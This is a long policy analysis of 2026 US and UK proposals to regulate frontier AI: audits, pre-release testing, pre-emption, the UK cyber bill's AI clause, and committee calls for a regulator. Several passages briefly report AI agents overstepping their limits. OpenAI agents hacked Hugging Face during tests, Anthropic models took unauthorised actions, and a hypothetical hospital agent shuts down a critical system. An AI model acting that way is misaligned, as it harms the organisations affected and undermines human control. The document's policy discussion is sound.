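In June 2026, two days after Trump signed the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for public comment. The draft would have written CAISI into law, so a future president could not abolish the centre by executive order. CAISI would have licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers.

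These audits would look for serious safety incidents. If an auditor found a possible hazard, the developer would have to report it or pay $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The article also quotes an industry objection to the "aggressive auditing regime". The auditors could not delay a launch, so the regime would be less aggressive than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on the point developers care about most.

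The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) defined acceptable risk mitigation partly by a model's anticipated benefits. These are much harder for an auditor to measure than how often a safeguard fails, because millions of people will use the model for different purposes. Developers are also likely to estimate the benefits more generously than their critics.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties would increase with their size and would include independent audits and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says a developer would have to publish a report on a new or substantially modified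 model before or at its release. The report would cover the model's capabilities, restrictions and risk assessments, but the developer could remove trade secrets and sensitive security details.

A developer could therefore publish its report and release its model at the same time, so outsiders could criticise the report only after customers had the model. The bill is stronger on internal use, because the largest developers would have to tell the Commerce Department about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which a review tied to release would miss.

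The new bill also raised the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation per day. The daily charge matters because a single $1 million payment might cost a large developer less than delaying a launch by a week. The bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Three of the four events that count as critical safety incidents do not require anyone to have been harmed. The commentary complains that officials would see a great deal but could act only on large events.

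### A duty of care and a power to block

The Senate draft, negotiated in talks led by Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, went further than the House bills. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report, based partly on two Senate aides, that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

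A duty of care would close one gap in the FTC's powers, because a developer could not escape it by promising customers less. But courts usually enforce such duties after something has gone wrong, by judging whether the company was careful enough, which would be too late to prevent a biological attack.

The draft would also let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. This power goes further than assessment but stops short of requiring approval, because a company could release its model unless officials blocked it in time. A slow agency could not delay a harmless model indefinitely, but it might fail to test a dangerous one before its release.

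The right to go to court answers part of Anthropic's complaint about the Commerce Department, which could restrict Claude by letter, but a ruling could come too late. If a judge took four months to decide in a developer's favor, open models might by then be as good as the developer's.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any deal had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Before the August recess, Cruz cancelled a markup, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the Senate bill as the most likely route to action that year but said it still faced obstacles. Less than three weeks later, the talks had stalled.

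The House "kill switch" bill would give the government power over models already in use. It appeared in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and would authorise officials to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Officials could use this power only after someone noticed a problem, and AISI took three days to notice what its own test agents were doing. The government also could not switch off an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

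### Pre-emption

Any federal law also has to settle what happens to state laws, which may be harder to agree on than testing. States have moved faster than Congress, and California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for frontier developers with Anthropic's support.

Developers would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and a national market is a good reason for Congress to set them. But pre-emption can leave people with less protection if Congress replaces state laws with weaker federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called a ten-year ban "too blunt".

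The Great American AI Act draft proposes a shorter period. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would displace state laws on AI development for three years, and that the idea had already brought Trahan significant criticism. Three years is a long time at the recent pace of AI development. AISI built a harder network because the earlier ones were too easy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it when Mythos Preview was less than eight months old.

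How much states would lose depends on what the federal law contains. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's rules on safety frameworks closely track state laws, and that its transparency reports largely match them. On those points, Californians would notice little difference at first. The harm would come later, if a new danger appeared and California could not respond to it. States would have only an indirect role in enforcing the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, since their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports but the federal attorney general would pursue the penalties.

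The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. Republicans such as Cruz would get a national standard, and Democrats such as Klobuchar would get compulsory testing. The exchange is fair only if both take effect together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a warning sign in a plan that OpenAI published in June, which specified the pre-emption of state laws in much more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the organisations that would assess models. If Congress passed a law like that, state protections could disappear years before anyone was ready to replace them.

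Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter condition in its *Advanced AI Framework*, that Congress should pre-empt state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures on catastrophic risk. Even then, under Anthropic's proposal, states could still regulate everything else, such as child safety, and complying with federal rules would not protect a company from being sued under state law.

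### Amodei's proposals

Amodei published the framework in June with an essay explaining his change of mind. Until then, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency laws, because it was unclear what form the dangers would take and rules written too early might have missed them. After Mythos Preview, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that frontier models should be tested and audited as aircraft are under the Federal Aviation Administration, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

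The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the first three worse. The framework applies to developers that meet both of these conditions:

- They develop models that need more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

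Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then get the full report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review, including whether it agreed with the report. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. Americans would learn more than they do under the June executive order, and more than the British public learns from AISI, which depends on developers' goodwill.

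The enforcement options are weaker than the comparison with aircraft implies. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft. Under the framework, an agency could act if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, or if an evaluation found that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm "as deployed". It could fine the developer or stop it from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem. It could restrict a model already on sale only in extreme cases, so a dangerous model could reach customers before the agency acted, and the agency might then block only the developer's later models.

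One suggested safeguard would also stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If government testers found a serious danger that the private evaluator had missed, the agency might have no grounds to intervene. Anthropic offers this safeguard as one option among several. Its wish for such limits is understandable, since it lost two products to a letter from the Commerce Department days after making the proposal. But Congress should be wary of adopting the safeguard unless government experts can act as the evaluator, which the framework would also allow.

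By September, Amodei was arguing that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He proposed "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to accept them without waiting for a law, and has since begun working with some. The Accord that six companies signed with Trump in September encouraged similar steps.

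The biggest weakness of the other plans is that they mostly begin with a finished model. Embedded evaluators would address this because they could watch a model during training, see how staff use it before launch and ask why a test result had changed. An evaluator who arrives 45 days before release sees only what the developer has decided to release. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them. Bank regulators have had the same worry about examiners who work inside large banks, and one remedy is to rotate them regularly.

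In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the overall pace of AI development. The last two go well beyond reviewing models. A model could pass every test and still break the speed limit if AI had done too much of the work of building it.

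Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026) was more critical in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company was winning, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a letter that September, a coalition asked for standards set by government.

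Karpf's objection is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the law, but a weaker reason to reject its proposal. Outside testing would also apply to Anthropic, whose own models have taken unauthorised actions against real organisations. The details deserve more suspicion than the general idea, because a few words in the definition of an independent evaluator could spare a developer a lot of trouble.

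### The case against compulsory review

Most opponents worry first about delay. Anthropic's Mythos Preview improved noticeably within about a month while keeping the same name, so even a 45-day review, much shorter than the FDA's ten months for a new drug, could end after the developer had already replaced the version under review. If every update started a new 45-day period, developers would have a reason to put off improvements, including better safeguards.

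Running the review alongside the developer's own tests, which have to happen anyway, would avoid some of the delay. Congress could also exempt small updates, and the FRONTIER Act already limits its reports to new and "substantially modified" models. Hospitals and banks could use the model to repair their systems during the 45 days, as the June order intends, provided the law did not treat this as a release. With these changes, the delay looks tolerable for the few models that are much more capable than their predecessors, but it would be hard to justify for routine updates.

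A second complaint is that regulation favours large firms. They can afford lawyers and safety teams, so a rule that costs every firm the same amount hurts small competitors more. These plans mostly address this by exempting small developers. A start-up with 20 employees would fall far below Anthropic's thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies.

Revenue thresholds are less help to a company that has just crossed them. A developer with $510 million in revenue would need the same audits as one earning many times more, and it might have fewer connections among the officials and evaluators who interpret the rules. This would probably matter most for developers of open-weight models, who cannot recover the cost of a review as easily because anyone can run their models without paying them.

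When Trump put off his executive order in May, he raised the objection that Chinese models could catch up while American companies wait for officials. Warner argued in an interview for PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the United States can strengthen safety without losing the race. His argument has some support from results on AISI's cyber tasks, where the best open models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones. A 45-day review would use up roughly 21% to 37% of that lead if it delayed every release by the full period, and less if it ran alongside other work.

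Some of the proposed rules could lengthen American developers' lead over Chinese ones, who can catch up faster if they steal an American company's weights or train their own models on its models' answers. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their weights, test their defences against intruders and watch for this kind of copying. But no American law can make Z.ai submit a model to the NSA before publishing it in China, so compulsory review would reduce the danger from American models but do little about the danger from foreign ones.

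The lack of government expertise is the most serious of the four objections. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year and has struggled to keep a director. If Congress gave it 45 days to examine each of a dozen models, the staff might do little more than run standard tests and file the results. Developers would still have to wait, and the public might assume that a reviewed model was safe.

Using private auditors avoids some of the hiring problem because audit firms can pay more than the government, but there are not yet enough of them. Anthropic concedes in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Auditors also have an incentive to please the companies that choose and pay them, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in the most important cases and paying evaluators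 from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent.

AISI's record shows that a government can build a capable testing body within a few years if it funds one. Congress could give CAISI a similar budget before making review compulsory, or at first require review of only the two or three most capable models each year. A law that set the deadline before CAISI had hired the staff to meet it would cause the delays opponents predict.

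## The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: new powers over AI developers

The UK already has the expert testers that Congress would need, but no law makes developers cooperate with them. As a partial remedy, on 19 October 2026 ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, that would let the government inspect AI companies and have their models tested. The bill is meant to protect services such as hospitals and electricity, so the clause is much narrower than a general law on frontier models.

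### What the bill does

The bill updates regulations from 2018 that require operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. Each industry has its own regulator, as in the UK's sector-based approach to AI, but these duties are legally binding, unlike the white paper's five principles.

Westminster Brief records a minister telling the Lords which other organisations the bill would cover:

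- data centres above a certain size
- large "load controllers", which manage the flow of electricity to and from smart appliances
- large and medium-sized managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT and often have deep access to their systems

Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers" and would get stronger enforcement powers, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. As introduced, the bill set the maximum fine for serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

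At first the bill did little about AI. In January, the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) told MPs that the bill had no specific way to flag AI incidents. The Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer proposed one the following month. Under his amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), an organisation reporting an incident would say whether it involved a new kind of failure by "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". This would include failures stopped before they did any damage.

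Near misses, such as the malicious code that a maintainer refused during AISI's July test, are worth reporting because the next attempt may succeed. By October, ministers were considering how the bill could help to identify near misses, explain AI incidents and protect against loss of control, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. They tabled the clause a week after that statement.

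### Which developers the clause reaches

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would cover AI companies anywhere in the world and let the government inspect them, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. Smith opposes the clause and emphasises how much it would allow. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a narrower purpose, to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring.

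These descriptions are compatible. After an incident, a hospital can examine its own records, but only the developer knows how it trained the model and whether the model had done anything similar before. An investigator who could question only the hospital might never find the cause.

It is less clear whether officials could make a developer change its model. Preventing a repeat may require such a change, but Smith lists only powers to inspect and test.

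The bill would cover an AI developer through its connection to an essential service. Smith gives the example of an energy company or data centre that uses an AI model, which could make the model's developer a critical supplier. She thinks this could also apply if the product was built on an open-weight model. That may be harder, because the bill as introduced let regulators designate only companies that supply a regulated organisation directly, and a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download may have no dealings with the energy company. The government would need a wider test to be sure of covering such developers.

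Parliament can pass a law that applies to foreign AI developers, but enforcing it abroad is difficult, as the ICO found when it spent years in court with Clearview AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. The largest American developers have offices and customers in Britain, which gives them a reason to comply. A Chinese developer that only publishes weights may have neither. Officials could still test its model without permission, but they could not make the developer explain how it trained the model.

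The committee also sees a need for international agreement. It has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

### The power to remove a supplier

Another set of government amendments, published in August, would give ministers a more practical power over foreign companies. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a senior minister could order organisations in critical industries to stop buying from a supplier, or to restrict, modify or disable products they already use. The order would go to the customer, such as a British hospital or power company, so it could work even if the supplier ignored the government.

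The amendments cover a supplier's services as well as its equipment, so they could probably apply to an AI model, although they are not specifically about AI. Ministers could use the powers only in circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, said the amendments would let the government "act before a threat materialises".

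Britain used similar powers to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G networks, but the new powers have fewer safeguards. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, and they could forbid the organisation that received the order from discussing it. A developer could lose its British hospital customers without learning why, and so would be told even less than the US Commerce Department told Anthropic. Secrecy may be justified if publicity would reveal a weakness to an enemy, but it would also prevent the company from correcting a fault or challenging a mistake.

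### Could officials use the clause before a model's release?

Neither Smith nor Telecompaper describes a duty to submit new models before release or a power to delay their release. The clause is also unlikely to be used for either purpose because it is linked to essential services, and a hospital or power company does not normally depend on an unreleased model.

There are two possible exceptions. A developer might already be within the bill because a power company uses its current model, and officials might then ask the developer to test the replacement before the company switches. Or a hospital might get early access to a new model, as trusted partners can under the American executive order. Whether the powers cover these cases will depend on the bill's final wording and the regulations that follow.

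Testing before release still depends on agreement. Narayan said on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to keep AISI's early access. He confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A legal right to test these models would have given ministers less need to negotiate.

A month after ministers tabled the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed legal access to models and safety evidence before release among the gaps in the UK's rules. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

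In terms of the three strengths of review, the clause would replace voluntary access with legally required access for some models, mostly after release. It would not make release depend on government approval.

### An AI agent shuts down a hospital system

Suppose a British software company sells hospitals an AI agent that fixes routine computer faults. The agent runs on an American developer's frontier model. One night a hospital tells the agent to free up storage, and it shuts down the system that delivers blood test results. The hospital has to cancel operations the next morning.

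The hospital first has to stop the agent. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to have an emergency way to "pull the plug" on agents. The Centre also recommends keeping records that link each action to a particular system or user, which would help the hospital work out whether the agent or a member of staff shut the system down.

The hospital then reports the incident. As introduced, the bill requires a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The health regulator can ask why the agent had permission to switch off such an important system. If the software company is large enough to count as a managed service provider, its own regulator can ask what precautions it took.

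Without the clause, the investigation might stop there. The American developer could help voluntarily, or because its contract with the software company required it, but it might prefer to blame the hospital's instructions. If the clause applied to the developer, officials could inspect the company, test the model in a copy of the hospital's network and require the developer to run its own tests. If the tests showed that the model often shut down important systems to complete a task, officials could warn every other hospital using it.

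The August power might not help in this case, because an accident with a storage task does not obviously threaten national security. It would be easier to use if a hostile government had tampered with the model.

Officials could investigate similarly if an agent at a large load controller switched on thousands of electric car chargers at once and overloaded part of the grid. But the bill would ordinarily not apply if an agent shut down a car factory, however expensive the damage, because carmakers are not on the list of essential services. In 2025 a cyber attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for weeks.

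### How far this departs from the sector-based approach

The white paper largely left foreign developers alone, so in the fictional recruitment case no regulator clearly had the power to make one correct its model. The clause would change this by letting the government deal with the developer directly.

However, the reason for acting would still be a particular use of a model. If one model disrupted a hospital and also treated job applicants unfairly, the clause would address only the disruption to the hospital. Two equally capable models could also be treated differently because a power company used only one of them.

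In finance, the Treasury had not used its similar power over critical third parties a year after it took effect. Ministers could likewise obtain the new powers over AI developers and rarely use them, particularly if AISI needed the developer's co-operation.

### Too much discretion

Smith's main objection is that Parliament had too little time to examine such broad powers. Ministers tabled the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. MPs had done their detailed work on the bill months before the clause existed.

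The government has promised more discussion. Narayan said he would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, but the clause followed just a week later. Telecompaper reports that ministers will consult industry and make secondary legislation. Consultation can improve the regulations, but it cannot narrow powers that Parliament has already granted in the Act, and Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

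She also fears that developers will delay their models in Britain or keep them out. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The figures show that the problem exists, but they are little evidence of this clause's likely effect, since the UK's 7% arose without it. Data protection law, online safety rules or a company's commercial plans could each have caused some of the delays.

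Still, losing access to frontier AI would make it harder to fix security flaws. Two government pilots had used it to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, according to Narayan. A developer worried about the new powers might keep selling to British shops and law firms but forbid hospitals and water companies to use its model. Those hospitals and water companies, which the bill is meant to protect, would then have weaker tools for defending themselves. Clear limits on when officials can inspect a developer, and on what they can do with its secrets, would make such a ban less likely.

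### Too narrow a scope

Other critics think the bill does too little. In July, senior lawmakers warned that it did not effectively incorporate AI, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. The clause partly addresses that complaint, but it covers only AI connected to services the bill already protects.

Ministers had defended this limit before they tabled the clause. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister says the scope is "tight" because the bill focuses on essential services whose failure would pose an imminent threat to life. That is a reasonable test for which organisations should have expensive security duties, but a less convincing one for which models officials may examine, because an agent that attacks a hospital may be running on the computer of someone with no connection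 to the health service.

Members of both Houses proposed several ways to widen the bill:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Birt's amendment | Cover companies that create, distribute or support software | Could bring in a very large number of companies |
| Safety test for AI services, in the August amendment list | Make regulated AI services prove that they can neither carry out nor support attacks | No test can prove this for a capable general-purpose model |
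| Alex Sobel's "kill switch" | Let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency | Would not stop a model running abroad |

Lord Birt's text, published by UK Parliament, would have come closest to treating AI developers like other software makers. The second proposal, in MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026), would probably exclude the best models altogether, because defenders and attackers need the same skills from them.

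Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, wanted powers for emergencies in which AI posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group Control AI backed his amendment. Shutting down a British data centre could stop an agent running there, but it could also cut off hospitals and businesses that used the same building, and it would not affect an agent running in Virginia.

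In September, peers also called for emergency shutdown powers. The response reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) was that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. This would bring more systems within ministers' reach, but would take far longer than passing an amendment.

### What has to happen before officials can use the clause

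Because the bill began in the Commons, MPs must agree to the changes made in the Lords before it can become law. Ministers must then consult industry and set out the details in regulations. As of December 2026, that work is still to come, so officials are unlikely to be able to use the new powers before 2027.

Ministers are also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are working on the plans, which Narayan described as "first steps". Officials can prepare to contain an incident and help the people affected without waiting for the bill, but until the clause takes effect they will depend on the developer's voluntary cooperation to find out what went wrong inside its model. Some MPs want a dedicated frontier AI regulator with permanent powers to investigate such failures.

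## Calls for a UK frontier AI regulator, and the government's refusal

In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees told the UK government to pass an AI law and set up a new regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights focused mainly on people whom AI treats unfairly, while the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused more on the most capable models. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to those models as a result.

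### The human rights committee's proposals

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025 and published its report on 14 September 2026. It has twelve members, six from the Commons and six from the Lords. Its chair is Alex Sobel, the MP who proposed a "kill switch" for data centres.

Part of the report covers the period before deployment, when a developer is still designing a system and a regulator might test it. Regulators had told the inquiry that their powers over AI begin when it is put to a particular use. Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom, the ICO and the equality regulator cannot approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. A company can therefore sell AI recruitment software without asking any of them.

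Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, compared AI with the pharmaceutical industry, which also does a lot of good and can do a lot of damage. "We would not dream of not having a specific medicines regulator," she said. Her comparison is a fair argument for specialist staff, but an AI regulator would have to cover a much wider subject. Recruitment software and a chatbot that answers biology questions fail in different ways, which is one reason ministers left AI to existing regulators in 2023.

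The committee wants the government to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk, with strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. It made 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). One would ban emotion inference, the use of software to work out people's feelings, for example from their faces or voices. Another would require due diligence from developers as well as from the organisations that deploy their systems.

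Due diligence means looking for harm a product might cause and taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In the fictional case of Ms Smith, the job applicant rejected by a biased tool, such a duty could require the foreign developer to check how its model treats different groups. But the developer would run these checks itself, and a regulator might not discover that they were inadequate until the tool had rejected thousands of people.

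The report also discusses prior approval, the strongest form of review, for high-risk activities. Under such a rule, a police force might need permission to use facial recognition on a crowd, but the developer of a general-purpose model could still release it without approval. The new regulator would cover the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, so it could at least question the developer.

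The government had two months to reply. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group joined other organisations and experts in complaining to the Prime Minister and the AI minister.

Ministers had already rejected a more drastic proposal from Sobel, who presented a bill on 8 September to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government said a ban was not the "right approach", but Figueiredo (2026) reports that it left open the possibility of narrower measures on national security.

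### Ten gaps in the rules for frontier AI

The business committee worked much faster. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said that companies must not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

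The committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks after that hearing and published it on 18 November. Most of the ten gaps it identified match something that had already gone wrong or a question officials had not been able to answer.

| Gap | A case that bears on it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Nobody has set a score on dangerous chemistry questions above which a model should stay off the market |
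| No legal power to access models | Anthropic twice declined to give AISI a new model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra were more reassuring than AISI's |
| Too little control over training, containment and internal use | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing |
| No safety evidence required before release | X could let users edit photographs with Grok without first showing Ofcom a risk assessment |
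| No compulsory incident reports | Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had to ask which rules required companies to report the Hugging Face attack |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The AI minister could only ask developers to hold back unsafe systems |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | People have already downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 |
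| Inadequate liability and redress | Ms Smith can sue the employer, but would struggle to hold the model's developer responsible |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | The committee's own witnesses had left their jobs before they testified |

The committee proposed an AI Safety Bill and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause or ban a model. The proposal would go much further than the October clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which affects developers only through essential services such as hospitals and power companies.

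A regulator would struggle to use a power to ban models fairly without a published standard for their safeguards. The US Commerce Department restricted Claude in June without having published one, and a British regulator could make the same mistake even with a proper law behind it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, should decide which risks society accepts. That is sensible, because AISI can measure how often a model breaks into a network but has no special authority to decide how much hacking ability the public should tolerate.

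For open-weight models, the regulator would have to learn of a planned release in time to stop it, which is difficult if the developer is in China and has no British office.

The committee does not expect one law to deal with all this. It suggests five approaches that would work together:

- targeted laws and regulations against known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches
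- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

A criminal law might deter someone from using a model to attack a bank, but it would not make the developer fix a safeguard that failed. A duty to prevent harm would apply to the developer, though a court would have to decide how much prevention was reasonable. The committee wants the government to explain how old and new laws would work together. Without such a plan, the new laws could make the patchwork that businesses complained about in 2023 more confusing.

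The committee also argues that regulation would help growth, because people will not adopt AI widely if they do not trust it, and that Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad. This is plausible but hard to verify. More than three-quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI in January without a frontier AI law, so distrust has not stopped large organisations from adopting it.

### Pressure on ministers before 6 December

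The government's public position had moved back and forth during 2026. In April, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered a written question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities by saying that the government wanted to regulate most AI through its uses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This repeated the white paper's position and was a weak answer to a question about the most dangerous systems.

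By the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during tests, and Narayan was in the cabinet. He told Reuters reporter Sandle that AISI's access to models gave Britain insight into frontier development. In August, IT Pro's *Reports* described accounts that the UK could consider regulation. In September, PoliticsHome's *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026), an article in the parliamentary magazine The House, turned Andy Burnham's campaign slogan, "For Us", into a question about whom technology was working for. Onwurah had asked Narayan that month whether ministers were considering legal requirements.

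On 30 November Byrne asked Burnham how Britain would deal with companies that use AI to improve AI without people involved. Burnham answered by reading from a letter AISI had sent him (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In it, AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development, and that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". Burnham said he wanted the day to start a new conversation about AI. Byrne thought many of the safety principles Burnham announced were already in the committee's report. Those principles fall well short of establishing a regulator that can ban a model.

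Days later the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm. Several large developers already let AISI do this, so Britain could move towards Metreweli's goal without a law by persuading the rest. But a norm that developers can ignore when a launch is urgent would not have helped AISI in September, when Anthropic withheld its models.

Her call carried weight because Britain's intelligence agencies see some of the threats ministers would want testing to reduce. In October her counterpart at MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, had described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

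### Reynolds's argument

Reynolds gave the government's answer on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December. Put together with what officials have said, the argument runs as follows:

1. American developers build the most advanced models first, and Chinese developers follow after a delay.
2. A British law cannot control development in those countries. If Britain made independent testing compulsory, developers might keep their new models out of the country.
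3. British companies would then lose useful technology, and AISI would lose the early access it needs to assess the risks.
4. A law meant to make Britain safer would therefore be counterproductive.

Officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator, according to a Guardian report relayed in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). Reynolds's own warning was about what would happen if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models".

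News reports differ on which law the business secretary was rejecting. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) describes a law to slow AI development, while Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes a requirement for independent tests. He appears to have opposed both, but the argument is much stronger against the first. A country where few companies train frontier models cannot slow the world's progress by itself, but it can still require a test before a company sells a model to its citizens.

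### Can Britain regulate models built abroad?

Reynolds exaggerates when he says that having rules with no one to regulate would be as bad as having players with no rules. He is mostly right about where developers build the best models, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other American developers have offices and paying customers in Britain.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It does this for many other imports. A foreign manufacturer of diagnostic software must meet medical device rules before selling it to a British hospital, and Ofcom can fine X even though X's parent company is American. A testing law could similarly make British sales depend on a developer's cooperation.

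Some of the danger comes from models that aren't sold in Britain. A criminal in another country could attack a British hospital using a model that its developer had withheld from the British market, and the hospital couldn't use the same model to find and fix its own flaws. In that case, a strict sales ban could make Britain less safe. Reynolds had a point when he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

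A test would do more good where the harm depends on British customers using the model, as when a hospital's AI agent shuts down the hospital's computers or a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice. Officials might also find a fault that the developer then fixes worldwide. AISI prompted such fixes without a law when it reported weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards.

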